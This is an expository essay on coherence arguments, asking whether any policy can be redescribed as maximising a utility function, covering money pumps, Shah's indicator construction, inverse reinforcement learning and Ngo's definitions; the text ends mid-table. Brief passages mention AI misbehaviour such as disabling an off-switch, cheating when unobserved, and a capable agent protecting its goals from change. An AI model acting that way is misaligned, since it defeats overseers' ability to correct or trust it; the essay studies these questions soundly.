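# Can behaviourally defined preferences make any agent look goal-directed?

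## Policies, preferences and what it means to pursue a goal

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers often describe an agent by its preferences, which they often infer from its behaviour. If a customer always chooses tea over coffee, for example, they infer that the customer prefers tea. The same method can make a robot that only twitches look goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, describes a score that gives such a robot 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation, and less for any other behaviour. The robot gets the highest possible score, yet hardly anyone would say that it wants to twitch, or that it wants anything.

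So either "maximises something" means less than it seems to, or an agent can have behaviourally defined preferences without having a goal. To tell which, we need some vocabulary, mostly from decision theory.

### Policies, states, histories and outcomes

An agent, in the broadest sense, is anything that acts in an environment. *Agents*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, counts dogs, worms, lamps and the wind as agents, but calls an agent "purposive" only if it prefers some states of the world to others and acts to bring about the ones it prefers. Treating a dog as purposive is still a modelling assumption, useful for some tasks and not for others. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from another AI textbook, makes a similar point about a pocket calculator, which could be viewed as an agent that chooses to display 4 after receiving "2 + 2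 =", although viewing it that way would not help anyone understand calculators.

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every history it could meet, including histories that never occur. The calculator chapter illustrates this with a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. The robot's policy is a table. If it has seen only that A is clean, it moves right; if it has seen that A is dirty, it sucks; and so on for longer sequences of observations. The policy includes a row for a robot that has seen a clean A twice running, even though a robot with working wheels never reaches that row, because it moves to B after the first look. With four possible observations at each step (either square, clean or dirty), a table for the first ten steps needs 1,398,100 rows, so in practice engineers write a short program that produces the same actions.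 *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that a rule that looks only at the present is also a policy in this sense, one that ignores most of the history.

A state is how the world is at one time, and a history (or trajectory) is the whole sequence of states (or observations) and actions up to a given time. For example, a bank balance of £500 tonight is a state, and the statement listing every deposit and withdrawal is a history. Two people with the same balance can have very different statements.

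An outcome is whatever a preference ranks, which may be a state, a history, or some coarse feature of either. A saver may care only whether her balance passes £10,000 by June. If she also cares whether any of the money came from gambling, the outcome has to include part of the history. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. On that definition, nobody can list the outcomes without first forming some view of what the agent cares about.

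### Preference orderings and utility functions

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. A utility function assigns numbers to the outcomes so that better ones get higher numbers. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could get 1, 2 and 3, or just as well 1, 2 and 100, because so far the numbers represent only the order.

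To give the gaps between the numbers a meaning, decision theorists bring in lotteries. Offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. Suppose that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok lands at

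1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

That sum is the ticket's expected utility. It multiplies each prize's utility by its probability and adds the results. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, Bangkok would be at 4, and the new scale would describe the traveller equally well.

All this presumes that she judges lotteries by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what her preferences must be like for that to hold. Their theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms:

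- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if Bangkok lies between the other two in her ranking, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok.
- Independence: mixing the same third prize into two options, at the same odds, does not change which she prefers. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

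An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has a utility function *u* such that it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected *u*. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. On the holiday scale, the two coin tosses have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.375, which puts them in the right order. Conversely, an agent that always ranks lotteries by the expectation of some *u* satisfies the axioms.

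The theorem provides a way to represent an agent. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* states the general result that an agent whose preferences satisfy such constraints "can be represented as having certain numerical beliefs and desires". The agent need not calculate anything. The axioms also don't favour any particular ranking, so a traveller who puts Amsterdam first and Cardiff last can satisfy them too.

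### Money pumps

The theorem gives no reason to satisfy its axioms. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay critical of much writing on the subject, argues that the theorem should be kept separate from arguments about exploitation, which are meant to supply that reason. The best known of these uses the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with the same goods it started with but less money.

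Gustafsson sets his version in a dean's office in 1955. A newly hired academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. She prefers B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for only a little less money, and she prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges her $20 each time. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

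Her preferences run in a circle, so they violate transitivity, and no assignment of numbers to the three contracts could fit them. They have also led her into a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, here keeping A and saying no, never does worse and does better in at least one case. A coherence argument extends this to the general conclusion that an agent will do worse by its own standards if it does not act as if it were maximising expected utility.

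The pump works only under certain assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) spells out two: the agent must be able to combine the goods with money, and she must be willing to pay something for each swap she prefers, whatever has happened before. She must also fail to look ahead. If she knew that all three offers were coming, she could reason backwards and see that accepting the second swap would lead to the third, leaving her back at A and $60 poorer. She would rather stop at C, so she would take the first swap and refuse the second. The dean would then get only $20, in exchange for a contract she preferred.

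Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers so that they also exploit an agent who plans ahead. The dean first asks her to pay a small fee to keep A, the contract she already has, and makes no further offers if she pays. If she refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer C. She knows that she would accept C at the last stage, so at the middle stage she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The opening choice is therefore between B and A minus the fee. Since she prefers A to B by some margin, she pays if the fee is small enough.

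### Preferences in the choices or behind them

The academic in the dean's office chooses according to preferences she already has. Economists have sometimes wanted to define preferences by choices instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed doing this without any reference to the mind, an approach that became known as revealed preference. Preferences defined this way are automatically complete as long as the agent always has to choose something, a point made in the encyclopedia's decision theory entry.

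Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish behaviourists, who hold that preferences are only constructs that redescribe what people do, from mentalists, who hold that preferences are real phenomena, like the electrons that physicists infer but cannot observe. Dietrich and List defend mentalism. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists also take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, although revealed preference still has defenders, at least for empirical economics.

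One difficulty for the behaviourist is that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may prefer that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. He cannot control the weather, so he never makes a choice that would reveal this preference. A behaviourist can ask what Marty would choose if he could, but that defines his preference by hypothetical choices instead of the actual ones the behaviourist meant to rely on.

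Even where choices are available, they can fit more than one set of preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Robert runs a hospital budget and wants only to save as many lives as he can. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options fall in between. His decisions fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 per life equally well. He may not have a price in mind. Perhaps he finds the idea of pricing a life taboo, and rearranges the budget until he can see no way to save more lives.

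A behaviourally defined preference is one that an observer ascribes to an agent only because it fits what the agent does or would do. A preference can instead be part of how the agent decides. For example, one chess machine might assign a number to each position it might reach and play towards the highest, while another looks up every move in an enormous table copied from the first. The two machines have the same policy, and therefore the same behaviourally defined preferences, but only the first uses anything like a ranking of positions when it moves. A redescription is a new account of the same policy in terms of different preferences.

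### Goal-directed, consequentialist, myopic

In the ordinary sense, a goal-directed agent aims to bring something about in the world. This sense is loose, but it still distinguishes a dog that goes round an obstacle to reach a ball from a robot that keeps twitching when tipped on its side. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the researcher Katja Grace describes the intuitive notion through signs such as behaving similarly across situations and accruing resources. Neither sign defines goal-directedness; a hermit, for instance, can have a firm goal without accruing resources.

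"Consequentialist" is a narrower word, and it is confusing because moral philosophers were already using it. In ethics, consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, a consequentialist agent is one that chooses actions for their later effects on the world, whatever it thinks of those effects morally. A burglar who picks a quiet street because he expects to get away is a consequentialist in the alignment sense but probably not in the ethical one. "Utility" causes similar confusion. Yudkowsky apologises for this in his essay and explains that utilitarianism, the doctrine that everyone's life or welfare counts equally, is a separate philosophy, and that a utility function can rank outcomes in ways no utilitarian would accept.

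A myopic agent chooses by what happens now or very soon and gives later effects no weight. One common way to write this down is to add up the rewards an agent gets at successive steps, *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, after shrinking the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait one step for 100 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 90 points now, so the agent waits, whereas with γ = 0 it is worth nothing and the agent takes the single point.

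Gustafsson uses "myopic" a little differently. In his book, an agent chooses myopically when it assesses each decision as if it were the only one it would ever make, which is how the academic lost her $60. She ignores the next offer, even though she may care a great deal about her salary in ten years.

### Where the question came from

The question in its current form comes from an exchange about advanced AI. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that an agent which avoids dominated strategies can be viewed as having consistent utilities. One of his examples of a dominated strategy was a diner who spends a penny switching between pizza toppings, only to end up with the original one. He added that people might be unable to spot a powerful machine intelligence's mistakes, in which case it would look coherent to them even if it wasn't.

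Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 with *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He distinguished two reasons for expecting AI systems to pursue goals. The first is that intelligence by itself implies goal-directedness, and the second is that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed machines. He argued only against the first, on the grounds that every policy, including the twitching robot's, maximises some utility function, so finding a utility function that fits an agent shows nothing about whether the agent has goals.

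## How any policy can be given a utility function that it maximises

Shah's proof that every policy maximises something takes only a few lines. Start with a policy written out in full, and give each action *a* after each history *h* a utility:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

At each step, the agent scores 1 if it takes the action its policy picks and 0 if it doesn't, and its total utility is the sum of these scores. Mathematicians call a function that is 1 when some condition holds and 0 when it doesn't an indicator function.

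Suppose that the policy never randomises and that the agent acts for exactly *T* steps. Each step adds at most 1 to the total utility, so no policy can total more than *T*. The original policy gets 1 at every step, because the utility function assigns 1 to the action that this policy takes after each history. Its total is therefore *T*, so it is optimal.

The policy still maximises *U* when the outcomes of its actions depend on chance. *9.3 Sequential Decisions*, another section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calculates a policy's expected utility over all the complete histories it could lead to. Here every such history is worth *T* and the probabilities sum to 1, so the expected utility is also *T*. This holds even if the agent is badly wrong about the probabilities. A man who takes his umbrella only when the forecast is sunny maximises the *U* built from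 his own habit, even if he often gets wet.

If the agent never stops acting, the plain sum is infinite and can't distinguish good policies from bad ones, but a discount factor fixes that. With γ = 0.9, the policy's total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Departing from the policy once lowers this total by 1 at the first step, or by 0.81 at the third.

### A two-step example

Suppose an agent acts twice and can play L or R each time. Its policy is to play L first, then R if it has just played L, and L if it has just played R. The last part never comes up, since the agent never opens with R, but a policy has to cover it. Four histories are possible:

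| History | First action | Second action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LL | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RL | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent plays LR and gets 2, the highest possible total. RL still earns a point for its second action, because the policy would play L after an opening R.

Shah's claim that any other policy gets less than the original one is slightly too strong. A policy that plays L first and then R, whatever the first move was, also produces LR and gets 2. The two policies earn different amounts only if something puts the agent in the position after an opening R, where the original policy earns 1 and the other earns 0.

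### The earlier version and a correction

Shah credited the construction to Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, though he thought he had also seen it elsewhere. The paper is about training an AI system with rewards from a second model, which has learned from a user's feedback what the user wants. Leike and colleagues wanted to show that some reward function could, in principle, rule out every kind of misbehaviour on their list, such as disabling an off-switch or cheating when nobody is watching. They defined *H* as the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and proposed a reward that the agent receives every few steps if and only if its history so far is in *H*. An agent that maximises this reward keeps its history in *H* if it can.

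They called this example trivial and listed practical questions it leaves open, including whether the reward model could represent such a function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data. They used the construction to argue that rewards are flexible enough to express any behaviour a designer might want, whereas Shah saw that flexibility as the problem. To convert one construction into the other, let *H* be the set of histories that a given policy could produce.

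The two versions differ slightly, however, as one of the paper's co-authors pointed out in the comments on Shah's essay. Suppose the action the policy prescribes ends the episode. If the agent takes it, it earns 1 and stops. If it does something else, it earns 0 for that step but gets to act three more times, and by following the policy each time it ends up with 3. The policy therefore does not maximise Shah's *U*. The proof assumed that every run lasts *T* steps, but here the length of the run depends on the agent's choices.

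The co-author's fix is to give the agent 0 forever once it departs from the policy. In the example, deviating then earns a total of 0, while following the policy earns 1. The 2018 paper's construction already did this, because a history that contains a forbidden action still contains it however well the agent behaves afterwards. Shah accepted the point and replied that he had been assuming an agent that never stops, for which either version works.

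In the L/R example, the repair changes the total for RL from 1 to 0, the same as RR. After an opening R, both actions now lead to a total of 0, so the function no longer records that the policy would play L there. Subtracting 1 from every step's utility in Shah's original version avoids this loss. The agent then gets 0 for each step that follows the policy and −1 for each step that departs from it. When all runs have the same length, this lowers every total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. When lengths vary, following the policy totals 0 however soon the run ends, and any run with a deviation totals −1 or less. After an opening R, playing L adds 0 and playing R adds −1, so the function still records that the policy would play L.

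### Policies that use chance

So far the policy has always picked a single action. Suppose instead that an agent plays L with probability 0.7 and R with probability 0.3. The natural extension of the indicator gives 1 to every action that the policy sometimes takes, so L and R both get 1. The policy is still optimal, but so is playing L every time or tossing a fair coin. The utility function therefore doesn't explain why the agent plays L more often than R.

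No choice of utilities for L and R makes the 70/30 mixture the only optimal policy. If L were worth 1 and R were worth 0.9, the mixture would have an expected utility of 0.97, and the agent would do better by always playing L. An expected-utility maximiser can mix two actions only if they have equal value, and then every mixture is equally good.

One way round this is to include the random draw in the history. If the agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and plays L when the number is below 0.7 and R otherwise, the draw determines its action. The original indicator then applies again, assigning 1 to L after a draw of 0.4 and 1 to R after a draw of 0.8. The 70/30 split comes from the draw, and the utility function only copies the rule that turns draws into actions.

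Another way is to change what the agent maximises. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that get a bonus for spreading their choices, which is called entropy regularisation. In the simplest form, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so a 70/30 split between L and R implies that L is worth ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more than R. The probabilities now carry information about the agent's preferences, but only because the modeller has assumed a particular link between them. A different assumption about how the agent randomises would give a different gap in value for the same behaviour.

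### Why the theorem adds so little here

Any policy maximises some utility function, yet von Neumann and Morgenstern needed four axioms to prove that certain agents can be represented as maximising one. Most of what these axioms require concerns lotteries. In a deterministic world, an agent that knows how things will turn out faces no lotteries, so continuity and independence don't apply. The axioms then require only that the agent's preferences over outcomes form a consistent ranking.

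Even that is easy to satisfy when the outcomes are whole histories. The L/R agent in effect makes one choice, of LR over the three other histories. Any ranking with LR at the top fits its behaviour, and the other three can come in any of six orders. An agent that chooses between L and R ten times picks one history out of 1,024, and the other 1,023 can be ranked in any order. Nobody can catch such an agent preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, because it lives through only one history. Nor can anyone criticise the academic who paid the dean $60 to end up with her original contract on these terms, because she may rank the history in which she makes and pays for all three swaps above all the others.

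Utility functions are normally useful because they summarise many choices compactly. Recording someone's choices between every pair of 100 holidays takes 4,950 entries. If the choices are consistent, 100 numbers are enough, and an observer can use them to infer choices he has never seen. The indicator function doesn't summarise the robot vacuum cleaner's policy in this way, because an observer would need to know every row of its table to work out which actions are worth 1.

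*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his point about the twitching robot but adds that knowing a utility function that the robot maximises doesn't help anyone predict its next twitch. The essay compares explaining behaviour with such a function to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it, an explanation that would fit any event.

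### What the agent would have done

One critic of Shah's essay objected that the argument assumes an observer who sees only a single history. Such an observer can always rank that history highest, but people often know a good deal about what a system would do in other circumstances, and that knowledge could show that its choices are inconsistent. The critic's example was a bacterium with limited energy swimming in search of food. A coherence theorem can yield predictions about how the bacterium will use that energy, which experiments could then show to be false.

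Suppose a rat can press a left lever that delivers cheese or a right lever that delivers nothing, and it always presses the left. It might like cheese, or it might just like the left lever. Suppose we then swap the deliveries and give the rat time to find out. If it moves to the right lever, it is behaving as if it likes cheese. If it keeps pressing the left, it can't be maximising a utility function that depends only on cheese and ranks having it above going without. It can't have the opposite preference either, because then it would have pressed the right lever before the swap. The only utility function over cheese that fits this behaviour is one that is indifferent to cheese.

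The test can rule things out only because the outcomes were limited to cheese and no cheese. An indicator function over histories and actions can be made to fit each rat. For the stubborn rat, it assigns 1 to the left lever throughout. For the other, it assigns 1 to the left lever before the rat learns of the swap and 1 to the right lever afterwards. A policy already includes these counterfactuals, so learning more of the policy just supplies more of the indicator function's values. The proof works in any environment with a fixed number of steps.

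Some counterfactual choices are harder to fit to a utility function. Someone might ask, for every pair of complete histories, which one the agent would choose. If the L/R agent would choose LL over RL, RL over RR, and RR over LL, the claim that it maximises a utility function over those histories is false, because no assignment of numbers fits all three choices. But the offer of a choice is also an event, and a history that contains the offer differs from one that doesn't. The choices can therefore contradict each other only if the questioner decides to leave the offer out of the description of the outcomes.

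Shah conceded the objection, perhaps more readily than he needed to. He agreed that maximising expected utility is no longer an empty claim once counterfactual behaviour is known, and said he might then change his title to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk. He didn't think this affected his main point, because the argument he was attacking assumes only that some future AI system is intelligent or coherent, and he asked how anyone could infer its counterfactual behaviour from that. Researchers could find out what a particular system would do in many situations and judge from that how coherent and how goal-directed it is, but Shah regarded this as a different exercise because it relies on facts about that system.

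His answer holds for the abstract argument. The critic can still apply coherence theorems to bacteria, or to a particular AI system, as long as he says what counts as an outcome or a resource. The best-known way to do that is to restrict utility to states of the world.

### The same fact in inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists also ran into this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to recover the reward function, for instance so that a robot can learn a task by watching a person do it.

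Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They found that the set is large, and called this degeneracy. The simplest function in the set is a reward of zero for everything. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) notes that this reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that no single experiment can rule it out, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may happen to behave exactly like an agent with preferences.

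Even when the reward isn't zero, an observer can't determine it uniquely from the agent's behaviour. Suppose we give every state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*) and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward each time the agent moves from *s* to *s*′. In the discounted sum of rewards, the amount added when the agent enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves. If the discount factor γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, only −Φ of the starting state remains over a long run, and this is the same for every policy. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change, so if one reward function fits the behaviour, infinitely many do.

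The indicator itself turned up in this literature before Shah's essay. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a reward of 1 if an action is the one the policy takes in the current state and 0 if it isn't. They pair each reward function with a "planner", a rule that turns rewards into behaviour, and they list three pairs that reproduce any policy whatever:

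- a reward of zero, with a planner that ignores rewards and always follows the policy;
- the indicator reward, with a planner that takes whichever action pays most at once;
- the indicator reward with its sign reversed, with a planner that takes whichever action pays least at once.

The second pair is a small version of Shah's construction. It avoids the problem of episodes that end early, because a planner that looks only at the immediate reward ignores the reward from three extra steps. The third pair describes an agent that has the opposite preferences and always does as badly as possible at satisfying them. In the L/R example, reversing the signs of the rewards makes LR worth −2, the lowest total of the four sequences, so an agent that always picks the worst action plays LR, just as a competent agent that prefers LR does.

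Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate, and argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule them out. They also prove, more generally, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Behaviour therefore places no limit on what an agent might want unless the observer assumes something about how well the agent pursues it. Shah assumes that the agent is a perfect maximiser, and even then the observer can always find a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour.

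Practitioners still have to choose one of the many reward functions that fit. Ng and Russell suggested choosing one under which the observed policy beats other policies by as much as possible. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) does something similar, using a small number of samples from a worse policy for comparison, such as one that acts at random. This rules out the zero reward, under which all policies do equally well.

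Preferring the reward function with the widest gap between the policy and its alternatives does not rule out the indicator, at least if the reward may depend on the whole history. In the L/R example, a player who chooses at random gets an average of 1 under Shah's version, while the policy gets 2. Under the repaired version the four totals are 2, 1, 0 and 0, so the random player averages 0.75 and the gap widens from 1 to 1.25. No reward function that gives between 0 and 1 per step can produce a bigger gap, so a method that only maximised the gap would select the repaired indicator. Ng and Russell assigned rewards to states, and rewards of that kind usually cannot express the indicator.

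The difficulty remains when rewards can depend on history. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to recover a "reward machine", a small device that tracks selected past events and sets the rewards accordingly. The paper treats the agent's policy over histories as known, but still describes the problem as ill-posed because several reward machines can make the same policy optimal. It calls the machine with the fewest internal nodes the minimal one.

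### The same behaviour under a new description

The twitching robot maximises the indicator, which is a different utility function from one that rewards twitching as much as possible. An agent that maximised the second function would have reason to protect itself from damage and to secure a supply of electricity. Someone who hears that the twitching robot maximises a utility function may worry about it because they have the second function in mind, but that function describes a robot that behaves differently.

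Suppose the robot's battery has enough charge for three more twitches, and spending one step plugging itself in would add enough for ten more. A robot that maximises the number of twitches plugs itself in and twitches 13 times. The robot that merely twitches does so three times and stops. Its indicator function assigns 1 to each of those twitches and 0 to plugging itself in, but also 1 to lying still with a flat battery, since that is what the robot does next. Shah made the same point to a commenter who asked about a robot driven by random numbers. He replied that if the robot breaks down, it must have been maximising a function that assigned 1 to breaking at that exact moment.

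Using the indicator function to train a new machine might produce a different policy, because training can go wrong, as Leike and colleagues warned, and leave the machine with habits that the twitching robot never had. Redescribing the existing robot doesn't change its policy, including what it would do in situations it never meets. For example, the robot's policy already determines whether it would plug itself in when its battery ran low, and describing it as a maximiser doesn't give it a new reason to do so.

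## States, histories and how finely outcomes are described

The indicator function works only if outcomes are whole histories, or at least include some record of what the agent has already done. People who call behaviour incoherent usually have simpler outcomes in mind, such as where the agent is or how much money it has. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined this difference in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a response to the exchange between Yudkowsky and Shah. His main example, which Yudkowsky had used earlier, is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Each lap leaves her back where she started with $150 less.

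Whether she has made a mistake depends on what counts as an outcome.

### A traveller who cares only about cities and money

Suppose the traveller gets a fixed daily reward for being in each city, measured in dollars, and can stay where she is for free. If she leaves a city with the highest reward, she pays $50 and can never get a higher daily reward than she would have by staying, so she ends up at least $50 worse off. A traveller who goes round the circle leaves every city, including the best one, so no fixed rewards for being in cities can make the circle optimal.

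For example, suppose a day in San Francisco is worth $30, a day in Berkeley $20 and a day in San Jose $10. Three days in San Francisco are worth $90. A lap with one day in each city is worth $60 but costs $150 in fares, for a net loss of $90. Some legs of the lap can be worthwhile on their own. Moving from Berkeley to San Francisco costs $50 and gains $10 a day, so it pays for itself in five days. The leg out of San Francisco can never pay for itself, because a day in either of the other cities is worth less.

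Even if the reward depends on her bank balance as well as the city, the circle can't be optimal as long as she would always rather have more money in any given city. Suppose the trip has no end date and she discounts later days a little. Call the most she can still get from a given city and balance her prospects there. Since staying is free, moving to a position with worse prospects is never optimal, so if the circle were optimal, her prospects would never fall along the way. But after a lap she is in the same city with $150 less, and her prospects must be worse, because with the extra $150 she could make all the same moves and be richer every day. So at least one leg of the circle was a mistake.

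Travelling round the circle can be optimal if the reward depends on the date. Suppose the traveller is a nurse who has a shift in San Francisco on the first day, San Jose on the second and Berkeley on the third, after which the rota repeats. She earns $100 for each shift and nothing for being in the wrong city. Travelling round the circle earns $300 every three days and costs $150, which leaves $150, while staying in San Francisco earns $100 over the same period. Skipping shifts always loses more in pay than it saves in fares, so the circle is optimal.

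A reward that depends on history, rather than on the date, can also make travelling in a circle optimal. Imagine a tourist who has already seen all three cities and, out of ordinary boredom, gets $100 worth of pleasure from a day in whichever one she has been away from longest, and none from the others. By travelling in a circle, she gets $100 worth of pleasure each day for a $50 fare. She can't do better, because the city she has been away from longest is never the one she is in.

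The proof also assumed that the reward comes from being in a city and not from getting there. If she enjoys each train ride as much as she would enjoy $60, she gains $10 a day by going in circles, even though neither the date nor her past matters to her.

### Ngo's two definitions of coherent behaviour

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences at a single moment, and those preferences cover hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. Yudkowsky's claim was about how agents behave over time. Ngo proposed two definitions to connect the axioms to this claim.

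Under the first, an outcome is a snapshot of the whole world at one instant, and each choice the agent makes is a choice between lotteries over snapshots. Its behaviour is coherent if some utility function *u* over snapshots fits all its choices in the following way. Every state *s* has a total value *V*(*s*), made up of the fixed utility of being in that state plus the expected value of the best course of action from there:

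*V*(*s*) = *u*(*s*) + the highest expected *V*(*s*′) that any available action offers, where *s*′ is the next state.

The agent must always have picked an action that achieves this maximum. Past events matter only for what they reveal about the present or future.

Under the second definition, an outcome is a history of the universe from beginning to end. No observed choices can be incoherent under this definition, as Shah had argued.

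The traveller is incoherent under the first definition, if she could have stayed put, and coherent under the second. Ngo infers that Yudkowsky must have had something like the first in mind. But Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires utilities to attach to states. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts with a set of outcomes, which can equally be cities, snapshots or histories, so anyone who wants the traveller to count as incoherent has to argue separately that she should care about states.

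Even when outcomes are states, an agent may be indifferent between all of them, and then the zero reward fits whatever policy it follows. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, which considers an agent that values only the state of the world at some final time, calls this case trivial. The traveller is not indifferent, because she pays fares and is assumed to care about money.

Ngo raised three objections to the state-based definition. The first is that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. People's goals can change because of brain damage or blackmail, for instance. He gave this objection little weight because he thought a very capable agent would usually protect its goals. The more power an agent has to achieve its current goals, the more it would lose if they changed.

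One reply to him went further and argued that an agent which can foresee changes in its goals would do better to bargain with its future selves. Suppose the traveller has a different favourite city each day, in the order of the circle, and would pay $60 to be in that day's favourite. Each day's self gains $10 by paying the $50 fare. If the traveller stayed in San Francisco, the self who likes it there would gain $60 without paying a fare. That self could leave $15 to each of the other two and keep $30, so all three would be better off than if they travelled the circle. The bargain requires selves who can trust each other, but it suggests that changing tastes are a weaker excuse for travelling in a circle than they first seem.

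The second objection is that the definition excludes ordinary goals. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at a single time can't establish whether she has succeeded, because even in the final year, records of earlier readers may be missing or forged. Shah suggested to him a similar case of someone who wants to play a great song from start to finish, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Ngo adds that most people care somewhat about how they act as well as what results, and that this too is a preference about histories.

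An engineer could get round this problem by adding a single bit to the state. The bit stays at 1 as long as someone has read the book in every year so far, and the author gets her reward if it is still 1 after a thousand years. This works well in a simulation, but the real world contains no such bit, and adding it to the description amounts to letting the outcome include part of the history. Ngo considers a more ambitious version, in which the laws of physics are reversible and so the exact present state already contains all the information about the past. He replies that preferences over states would then have all the same problems as preferences over histories.

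His third objection is more damaging. The traveller never returns to quite the same state. She is a little older, remembers the trip and may be sunburned. Strictly speaking, she chose between one set of snapshots on Monday and a different set on Thursday, so her choices can't conflict even under the first definition. Observers normally ignore such details. Most people would call someone inconsistent for refusing an ice cream and accepting the same offer a second later, even though the second ice cream comes with a memory of refusing the first. But the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory, or about exactly when some leaves rustled.

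Ngo concluded that the claim "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" has content only if we sort outcomes by the features people consider important, and that the standard coherence arguments then no longer apply. He preferred to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, an openly subjective concept. He later wrote in a note that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

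The conclusion is a little too strong. Once somebody has fixed a coarse description, the mathematics applies to it as well as to any other, as in the proof about cities and money, but it doesn't determine which description to use. We can also include dates and still catch some inconsistencies. Suppose the traveller holds a ticket that puts her in San Francisco on 1 June. She swaps it for a San Jose ticket, swaps that for a Berkeley ticket, and then pays $50 to get the San Francisco ticket back. All three tickets are for the same day, so neither a rota nor a changing taste for cities explains the swaps. To defend her, someone would have to say that she values the swapping itself.

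Another reply to Ngo proposed a principled criterion: two histories count as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents in our world is likely to favour one over the other. Suppose a robot twitches according to one random sequence. No designer or selection process is likely to favour that sequence over another, so both belong to the same outcome, and no utility function over such outcomes can single out the robot's actual twitches. This restores some content to the claim, but only by relying on a guess, from outside decision theory, about designers and selection processes.

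### Tasks that no reward on states can express

Reinforcement learning researchers usually specify a list of states and actions in advance and use a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Such a reward, called a Markov reward, does not depend on how the agent reached its current state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

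Their central example needs only two states and two actions. Picture an agent that goes through two rooms and presses a left or right button in each. Its task is to press a different button in each room, so LR and RL are acceptable and LL and RR are not. Let the rewards for L and R be *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second. The totals are:

| Buttons pressed | Total reward | Acceptable? |
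|---|---|---|
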